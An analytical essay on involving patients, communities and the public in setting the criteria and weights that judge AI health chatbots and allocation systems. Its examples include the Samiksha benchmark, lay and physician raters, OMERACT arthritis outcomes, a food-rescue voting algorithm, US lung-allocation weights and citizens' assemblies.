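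A well-informed patient can judge AI answers more strictly than a doctor does. *A proof-of-concept study for patient use of open notes* (Salmi, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) had a patient with experience of a brain tumour and her neuro-oncologist score three models' answers to questions about a clinic note, using the same eight criteria. The patient's scores were slightly lower on most criteria, including clarity, empathy and use of evidence. The pair's average scores were closest for accuracy and for how easily a patient could act on the answer. On individual answers, they agreed least about empathy and use of evidence. The result can't be generalised, because there were only two raters and the patient helped to write the study.

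### A benchmark built with Indian communities

In these studies, researchers chose the criteria and patients or parents applied them. Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, gave communities a larger role. They built Samiksha, a benchmark for health chatbots in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, in three stages.

The researchers first interviewed five Indian civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which had already launched chatbots. The organisations described what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. The researchers turned the interviews into a list of topics and a set of grading criteria.

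Next, 15 paid data workers, five for each language, wrote 810 questions based on their own concerns. Three models answered every question. Twenty-three data workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, graded the answers "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four criteria: clear language, helpfulness, apparent accuracy, and enough detail without repetition. They also compared pairs of answers and recorded a spoken explanation of their preference.

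The questions are probably the communities' most valuable contribution. In one, the older women in a family say a baby should be breastfed immediately after birth, but the hospital's doctors prevent it. In another, someone with diabetes doesn't feel like taking tablets and asks how to control the disease without them. To answer these well, a chatbot has to address family authority and reluctance to take medicine as well as the medical facts. Physicians could also write such questions, but they may not know which conflicts are common at home.

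The researchers' examples influenced some of the workers' questions. After seeing one about snakebite, several workers asked about rat bites. The questions also tended to be less urgent than those people ask in practice. The workers were 19 to 36 years old and all but one had been to university, so they represented only part of the communities the organisations serve.

The communities had less influence on the criteria. The organisations wanted a chatbot to start by asking for missing details, reassure people without giving orders, take account of their families and, where appropriate, direct them to care nearby. The researchers condensed this into four criteria, partly because each test consisted of one question and one answer. None of the four specifically covers asking for details, family circumstances or local care. The organisations also disagreed with one another, which left the researchers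 to settle the differences. One organisation favoured reassuring answers that might be slightly optimistic, while another wanted complete facts with references.

### Whether a model can grade for the community

Hamna and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, to grade the same answers. Each model's scores correlated with the people's scores at only about 0.13, while the two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.40. A correlation of 0.13 means that a model's scores could account for less than 2% of the variation in people's scores.

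The correlations were lowest for helpfulness, at 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M. Both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks. People and models both ranked Llama 3.1 last of the three chatbots, but people ranked Qwen3 first overall, while GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first.

A low correlation doesn't prove that the models graded badly, because people's scores also contain some noise. Suppose that two community members' scores for the same answers would correlate at only 0.25. Even a perfect measure of the community's view would then correlate at only √0.25 = 0.5 with one person's scores. Correcting for this would raise the observed figure to

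0.13 / 0.5 = 0.26

which is still weak. The models' narrow range of scores may have lowered the correlation further.

The close match between HealthBench's model grader and physicians therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will grade as patients would. If patients wrote a criterion on helpfulness and a model like GPT-4o applied it, the agent would learn to produce what the model scores as helpful. The developer would need to check the grader against patients' scores first.

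### What lay readers miss

The Samiksha graders found accuracy hard to assess, even though the researchers had asked only for their general impression. They were more confident about clarity, relevance and conciseness. For *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answer the same 30 questions from an online forum where people ask doctors for advice. Ten lay people and five physicians then rated the 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

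The lay people rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. The physicians found clear differences and gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy, completeness, appropriate urgency and low potential for harm. The lay people instead rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. Both groups could be right, because three models can be equally easy to understand and still differ in accuracy. The results therefore don't show that lay people can't tell good medical advice from bad.

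Trustworthiness is the most worrying of the lay ratings because people trusted all three models about equally, although physicians thought one was more accurate. Among Gemini's answers, however, lay people tended to place more trust in those that physicians rated as more accurate. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Training that rewarded an agent only for ease of understanding could therefore favour answers that leave out something important.

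The study was small, and the lay raters were about 25 on average. The physicians reported very few invented facts, at most 1 in 150 ratings for any model, so the study doesn't show how lay people respond to serious errors.

Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with patients in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*. They collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery from German patients and had GPT-4o and specialists answer them. In an online survey, 189 patients each received ten questions with both answers, without knowing who had written which. Overall, 64.9% preferred the model's answers, 18.5% preferred the specialists', and the rest rated them equally.

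On a scale from 1 to 5, patients rated the model's answers 4.5 for completeness and 4.1 for empathy, compared with 3.4 and 3.2 for the specialists' answers. The model's answers were more than twice as long. Patients found them slightly too long and the specialists' answers too short, so their preference doesn't contradict the caregivers' complaints about length. Patients and caregivers both seem to have wanted more than a busy doctor writes, but not everything a model could add.

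Another specialist, who also didn't know the source of the answers, found that 13 of the model's 200 answers and 9 of the human specialists' needed correction. Chance could easily explain the difference. But one of the model's answers was potentially dangerous because it left out critical information. In a less serious case, the model described the gastric band as an alternative to other operations without explaining that surgeons now rarely use it. Most patients would have no reason to suspect either omission.

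It isn't clear whether the patients saw the original answers or the corrected ones, so the study doesn't show that they preferred faulty advice. If patients preferred the 13 uncorrected answers about as often as the others, a reward based on their choices would reinforce roughly eight of them. Researchers could test this by planting errors in some answers, as Farrow and colleagues did, and asking patients to compare them with the correct versions.

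### Whether people make better decisions

Patients' ratings and physicians' rubrics both score an answer, but a good answer is of little use if it doesn't help someone decide what to do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people do that. The study randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or a source of their own choice. Each participant had to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and choose a course of action.

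The models did not improve people's decisions. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. In the 30 conversations they inspected, users often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. Neither existing benchmarks nor simulated patients had predicted these problems.

This is the strongest evidence here against relying on either group's opinion of a finished answer. A physician who grades a reply to a complete written case can't see what a real user would have forgotten to mention, and a patient's satisfaction doesn't show that she chose the right action. The Indian organisations had identified part of the problem when they asked for chatbots that start by asking for missing details. HealthBench's physicians also reward asking for context, so either group could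 write a suitable criterion. Testing it properly, however, requires real conversations.

The scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own symptoms more carefully than those of an imaginary patient. All three models are also well behind today's best. Newer models may ask better questions, but researchers would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether this helps people decide. They would still need someone with medical knowledge to judge which actions were right.

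### Who can judge which criteria

The studies support dividing a rubric's criteria by what someone needs to know to judge them. The table shows one way to do this. Its last column depends more on the argument about personal priorities than on rating studies, which have rarely involved advice about participants' own lives.

| Lay people can judge | Lay people usually can't judge | Only the person concerned can judge |
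|---|---|---|
| Is the language clear? | Is the dose correct? | Does the answer address her main worry? |
| Does the answer say what to do next? | Is that step medically safe? | Is she willing to take that step? |
| Does it say when to seek help? | Is the advice urgent enough? | How much worry or inconvenience would she accept to avoid a risk? |
| Does it give reasons and name its sources? | Do the sources support the claim? | Do the reasons matter to her? |
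| Is it a reasonable length? | Has it left out a serious risk? | Does the advice fit her family, faith and budget? |

The two entries in each row start from a similar concern, so broad criteria such as "helpful" or "complete" blur them together. A caregiver can confirm that an answer says when to take a feverish child to hospital, but a doctor has to check that it doesn't advise waiting too long. The rubric should score these two points separately, with a different grader for each. Doctors can also judge most of the first column, but Han's results suggest checking their guesses about what families find helpful.

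The last column also shows a limit on what a panel of patients can do. Caregivers disagreed about empathy, so a panel's average wouldn't show whether a particular parent would find a warm answer comforting or insincere. A panel can write a criterion that rewards the agent for finding out what someone wants, but that person has to say whether the agent understood her.

One question in the German study shows how professionals and patients could divide the work of judging answers. A patient asked whether he could fast during Ramadan after a gastric bypass. The specialist advised against it because it would be hard to get enough food and fluid. The model also mentioned the risks, but told him either to avoid fasting or to work out a personal plan with professional help. Surgeons and dietitians would have to judge whether any such plan is safe. Other patients could judge whether the explanation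 is clear, but only he can say how much the fast matters to him and whether the answer gave that enough weight.

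## Whether public participation changes the objective

Participation changes the objective only if a criterion, weight or limit ends up different from what the experts would have set by themselves. A developer can ask patients to judge an agent's answers and still leave the rubric unchanged. Arnstein's ladder ranks how much power people have, but residents with full control of a plan might still choose what the planners wanted. To tell whether participation made a difference, researchers need a record of what the experts wanted before anyone else was consulted, and few projects keep one.

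### Fatigue in arthritis trials

A drug trial's objective is made up of the outcomes researchers choose to measure. *OMERACT* (Tugwell, Boers and colleagues, 2007) describes an informal international network that has worked since 1992 to improve these choices for arthritis and related diseases. Its expert working groups prepare recommendations for a conference held every two years. The recommendations include "core sets", the outcomes that every trial of a condition should measure.

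The early core sets for rheumatoid arthritis covered daily functioning, blood tests for inflammation and the clinician's own assessment, among other things. They left out fatigue, which affects 42% to 90% of patients, depending on the study. Pain is the only symptom patients find more bothersome. According to *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness*, the core sets also left out sleep, morning stiffness and how well patients felt able to cope.

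Patients joined the OMERACT conferences in 2002, and 46 patients from 12 countries, with seven different conditions, had taken part by 2011. Kirwan and de Wit (2011), in *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT*, describe them as equal partners in every session, credit their involvement with bringing fatigue into the core set, and say that trials now widely measure it. The timing supports crediting patients, since the experts hadn't added fatigue in the ten years before patients joined. But Kirwan and de Wit relied partly on their own experience of OMERACT, and they don't count how many trials measured fatigue before and after the change.

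Experts still did most of the work between conferences, when the working groups draft their proposals. Kirwan and de Wit name changing this as the main task that remains. *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research* describes a later revision of the core set for psoriatic arthritis, which had five patients in the working group and one on its steering group. The team also ran focus groups in seven countries. The revised set includes fatigue among the outcomes that every trial should measure.

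However, measuring an outcome doesn't give it any weight. Many rheumatoid arthritis trials judge a drug by the ACR20 standard. A patient counts as a responder if her numbers of tender and swollen joints both fall by at least 20% and she improves by at least 20% on three of five other measures: pain, disability, inflammation in the blood, her own overall rating and her doctor's. Fatigue is not on the list, although it may affect her overall rating. A drug could therefore meet this standard and leave patients as tired as before. Similarly, an AI agent could score well without reducing patients' fatigue if its developers recorded fatigue but gave it no points.

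### Models that vote on food deliveries

At 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, participants directly influenced the numbers. Shops and canteens offer the charity spare food, a dispatcher chooses a shelter, pantry or other organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. About 20% of the organisations received 70% of the food, partly because dispatchers chose those they had used recently.

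*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports a year of work on an algorithm to recommend which organisations should receive donations through a charity. The participants were three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organisations. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The computer used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to factors such as driving time, local poverty and the weeks since the last delivery. Fifteen people also wrote their own scoring rules. When asked which version better expressed their beliefs, ten chose the computer's estimate and five chose their own rules.

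When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The algorithm combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives an option in place k out of m

m − k points.

The participants decided that some votes should count more than others. On average they gave the staff 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because there were three staff, each staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100, compared with 3 for each person from a recipient organisation. Suppose a staff model ranks three shelters A, B, C and a recipient's model ranks them B, C, A, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. With equal votes, B beats A by 3 points to 2. If the staff model's vote counts five times, A beats B by 10 to 7.

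The researchers chose the Borda rule and the list of factors, selecting factors that stakeholders had mentioned most in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. A human dispatcher still makes the final choice from the top 12 recommendations. The people who eat the food had no vote, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them.

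The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, from 0 for equal shares to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

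The more equal shares are weak evidence for participation. Choosing recipients at random made the shares even more equal, with a Gini index of 32, so almost any method that ignored the dispatchers' habits would have spread the food more widely. The staff's three models also gave a lot of weight to the time since the last delivery, so an algorithm built from them alone might have done nearly as well. Lee and colleagues could have tested this with the same data but don't report doing so.

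The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that public participation changed the objective. Under the dispatchers, the organisations that received food had about the same poverty rates as all the eligible organisations, as they would if deliveries were random. The staff put most weight on driving time and how recently an organisation had received a delivery, whereas the other groups weighted nearly all the factors about equally, including poverty and income. The outside participants therefore probably moved food towards poorer areas, although proving it would require a comparison without their votes.

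Participation also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied widely, and one staff member began to question how much driving time should count. One volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to fresh food.

### Weights for donated lungs

In the United States lung allocation system, experts set down their own weights before they asked the public, which allows a comparison that the other cases don't. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules. Its old system sorted patients into 36 classes, partly by their distance from the donor. A patient 249 nautical miles away with an identical blood type came before a much sicker patient 251 nautical miles away with a compatible one. Since March 2023, each patient has had a score out of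 100, calculated by adding up weighted ratings, like the scores for the two care plans.

In February 2020, a workgroup of experts ranked medical urgency and being under 18 as the top priorities for allocating donor lungs, at about 26% and 25% of the score (OPTN, *Meeting Summary*, 2020). That summer, OPTN invited the wider transplant community to compare the same goals in pairs. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part and spent an average of eight minutes on it. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) gives the final weights.

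| Goal | Old policy, estimated | Lung committee | Community, with its six groups counted equally | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Biology that makes a match harder | 5% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Having donated an organ | None | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Short distance and easy transport | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

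The published figures for the committee add up to only 91%, so small differences in that column may not be meaningful. The 81% for distance is inflated because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away.

The largest change is the fall in the weight on distance, but public participation doesn't explain it. The expert committee wanted 9% and the community 10%, so the experts would have made almost the same change alone.

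Participation seems to have most affected the balance between urgency and survival. Of the weight on these two goals, the committee put about 75% on urgency, but the final score weights them equally, as several of the community's groups had. Some participants also complained that one year was too short to judge survival. The committee extended the period to five years after an analysis found that five-year predictions were about as reliable as one-year ones.

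Transplant hospital professionals and the general public also disagreed with the committee. The professionals, the largest group at 44% of participants, gave urgency a weight of 56%, and the public gave it 36%. Asking more professionals would therefore have moved the committee's weights much of the way to the final ones. Simulations also influenced the decision by showing that equal weights gave the best combined survival before and after transplant.

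Few of the people with the most at stake took part. Patients and their families made up 31% of participants, but according to OPTN's *Meeting Summary* (2020) for 15 October, two thirds of them had already received a transplant or had a relative who had. Only 17%, about ten people, were waiting for lungs or had a relative who was. Many of the patients lived near Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

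The choice of weights affected how many people died on the waiting list. In the simulations that gave distance and transport 10% of the weight, these deaths fell from 435 under the old policy to 260 when urgency and survival counted equally, and to 231 when urgency counted twice as much as survival. Across all the scenarios that Valapour and colleagues simulated, deaths on the list fell by 36% to 47%. If more people still waiting had taken part, they might have put more value on preventing the additional 29 deaths.

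The committee also overruled the community on past organ donors, giving them a weight of 5% when participants had wanted about 12%. Miller and Alcorn explain that such donors very rarely need lungs and that a higher weight would take points from other goals. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because raising the weight to 12% and shrinking the others in proportion would have kept patients who had never donated in the same order relative to one another. The committee also argued that the urgency rating already reflects any harm from donating. That is a good argument if the aim is to meet medical need, but participants may have wanted to reward generosity.

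Experts kept control of the scales that turn a patient's condition into points. On a straight-line scale for urgency, someone likely to live for half of the coming year without a transplant would receive about half the 25 points. The committee chose a curve that gives that person fewer and reserves most of the points for people with only days left. It reasoned that losing one day takes away a quarter of the remaining chance for someone with four days left, but only 1% for someone with 100. The public exercise didn't ask about this judgement of fairness.

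Doctors can ask a review board for an exception when they think the score understates a patient's need. OPTN (2024) reports that the number of registrations with at least one such request rose from 169 to 307 in the first year after the launch. In September 2023 the network changed how it awards points for blood type. It did so because transplant results showed that patients with type O were receiving too few transplants, not because of another public exercise. Monthly exception requests then fell before levelling off.

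### Planning agents and simulated residents

Researchers in urban planning have tried to represent residents without asking them. In 2023 Yu Zheng and colleagues at Tsinghua University used reinforcement learning to train an agent to lay out land uses and roads. They rewarded it for putting services within easy reach, providing green space and keeping traffic efficient. Its plans scored higher on these measures than human planners' did, and planners who worked with it produced better-scoring plans in less time. The researchers chose the measures themselves, and no residents decided how much each one should count.

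In 2024 another Tsinghua team, led by Zhilun Zhou, added residents simulated by language models. One model played a planner and drafted a plan. Others played thousands of residents with different backgrounds, who discussed the plan in small groups while the rest listened. The planner then revised it. In tests on two districts of Beijing, the method beat human experts on access to services and green space. It also did better than earlier methods on measures of residents' satisfaction and inclusion, but the residents whose satisfaction was measured were simulated too. Later that year, Hang Ni and colleagues extended the approach into a repeating cycle: simulated residents "live" in a plan, and a model judges the result before the next revision.

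Simulating people's views with a model doesn't count as participation. A simulated resident's answers come only from its profile and the model's training, so planners can't learn from them what people learn by living on a street. If the food charity's staff had written profiles for simulated volunteers, they would probably have made short drives the volunteers' top priority, and the simulation would have repeated the staff's mistake. In the Samiksha study, GPT-4o's grades also bore little relation to community members' grades.

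Better models could narrow that gap, but a simulated resident would still have no stake in the result. It won't live on the street, and it can't withdraw consent, complain to the council or vote councillors out. Developers can use simulations to find faults in a plan before showing it to the public, but they shouldn't describe the result as what residents want. The word "stakeholder" can easily obscure the difference between real and simulated people. Vineis and colleagues apply it to any "real or symbolic entity" that the decisions affect, and their system accepts rewards that researchers have made up as well as rewards from real people.

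### Participation as cover

The sociologist Mona Sloane and colleagues argued in 2020 that organisations can use participation as cover, which they called "participation washing". A company can hold a workshop, take people's ideas and unpaid time, and then cite their presence to defend a system they couldn't change. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, similarly warns that organisations can co-opt participation or confuse it with other activities, and asks who mainly benefits. It also treats refusing to take part as a form of participation. A developer who counts only completed questionnaires would miss people who stayed away because they objected to the system itself.

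The evidence suggests that these critics describe the usual case. In 2023 Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 AI researchers and practitioners. Most projects consulted people about limited questions, and very few let them decide anything important. Vineis and colleagues describe two further objections. Michael Feffer and colleagues say that many projects collect people's preferences once and never build them into how decisions are made. Maas and Inglés want the people affected to have enforceable power over monitoring, auditing and later changes. Later changes mattered for the lung score, which the network altered within seven months.

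Defenders can reply that consultation is sometimes enough. The lung committee kept the final decision and still moved a long way towards the community's view on survival. But the committee was free to ignore the community's views, as it did with organ donors.

### Who speaks at planning meetings

Giving more power to whoever turns up can make an objective less representative. Katherine Levine Einstein, David Glick and Maxwell Palmer studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns. The people who spoke were more likely than other voters to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners. About 15% of speakers supported the proposed housing, and more than 60% opposed it. Yet in 2010 most of the state's voters chose to keep a law that makes affordable housing easier to approve. An agent that learned its priorities from the meetings would build too little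 housing for people who couldn't attend or hadn't yet moved in.

Public meetings about new housing became easier to attend when they moved online during the pandemic, but Einstein and colleagues found that the speakers were still unrepresentative and still mostly opposed to new housing. A video call still attracts mainly neighbours who feel strongly about a project, because someone who might rent a flat there in three years has no reason to join.

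Random selection works better because the organisers approach people who would not have volunteered. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 brought together 99 people, chosen to match the population, to consider the country's ban on abortion. After hearing evidence, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion without requiring a reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. The two votes were on different questions, but the assembly's views were much closer to the public's than those of the Massachusetts speakers were.

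Random selection doesn't completely remove self-selection. Climate Assembly UK sent letters to 30,000 households, and only about 6% produced a volunteer. The organisers then chose members from the volunteers to match the population on traits including age, education, ethnicity and concern about climate change. This can't correct for traits they didn't measure, such as confidence in speaking to strangers.

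The evidence on payment is thinner. British Columbia's Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform paid its members 150 Canadian dollars a day in 2004, and nearly all of them stayed for the full year. Ireland's assembly didn't pay its members and had to replace many of them. The assemblies differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Payment makes it possible for more people to attend, but it doesn't resolve conflicts with work. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, and 8 of their 23 participants still dropped out after the first session or two because their jobs or schedules had changed.

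Even a representative group may not get to choose the rule that combines its members' views. More than 1,500 municipalities let residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget, and the city normally picks the counting method. Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, tested counting methods with 215 non-experts. In one experiment, students chose projects for a small shopping centre. Most found the task too technical until the researchers offered them five packages, each produced by a different rule. Some newer rules, designed to be fair, gave results very different from what participants thought appropriate, while simpler rules came closer. The students came from computing and engineering courses, so other residents might choose differently. But the experiment shows that giving people a rule's results is a practical way to let them judge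 it. At the food charity, several participants approved of the Borda rule but struggled to think of an alternative.

### When participation made a difference

Patients changed what arthritis trials measure because they could add an outcome that wasn't on the experts' list. In the lung exercise, participants weighed goals the committee had already chosen, so they could change the weights but were unlikely to reveal a missing goal. Developers who want patients to do more than adjust a rubric need to invite them before anyone settles the criteria.

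The objective also needs a fixed rule for incorporating people's answers. At the food charity, each participant's model voted on every recommendation, so nobody had to interpret a workshop report. The lung exercise had no such rule. The committee tended to keep the community's weights when the simulations supported them, as with survival after transplant, and reduced them when it had a reason to, as with organ donors. Experts need some freedom to adjust the weights, because participants can't foresee every effect of a weight. But the committee published its own weights, the community's weights and its reasons for the final ones, so outsiders can challenge each decision.

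Patients may change the weights in an agent's objective without changing what it recommends. Suppose experts give risk, function and low burden weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a panel of patients changes them to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The objective is different, but the agent still recommends plan A, which now scores 6.8 against 6.6 for the alternative. To find out whether participation matters in practice, a developer should run the agent on the same cases with each set of weights, then publish how many recommendations differ and which patients they affect.
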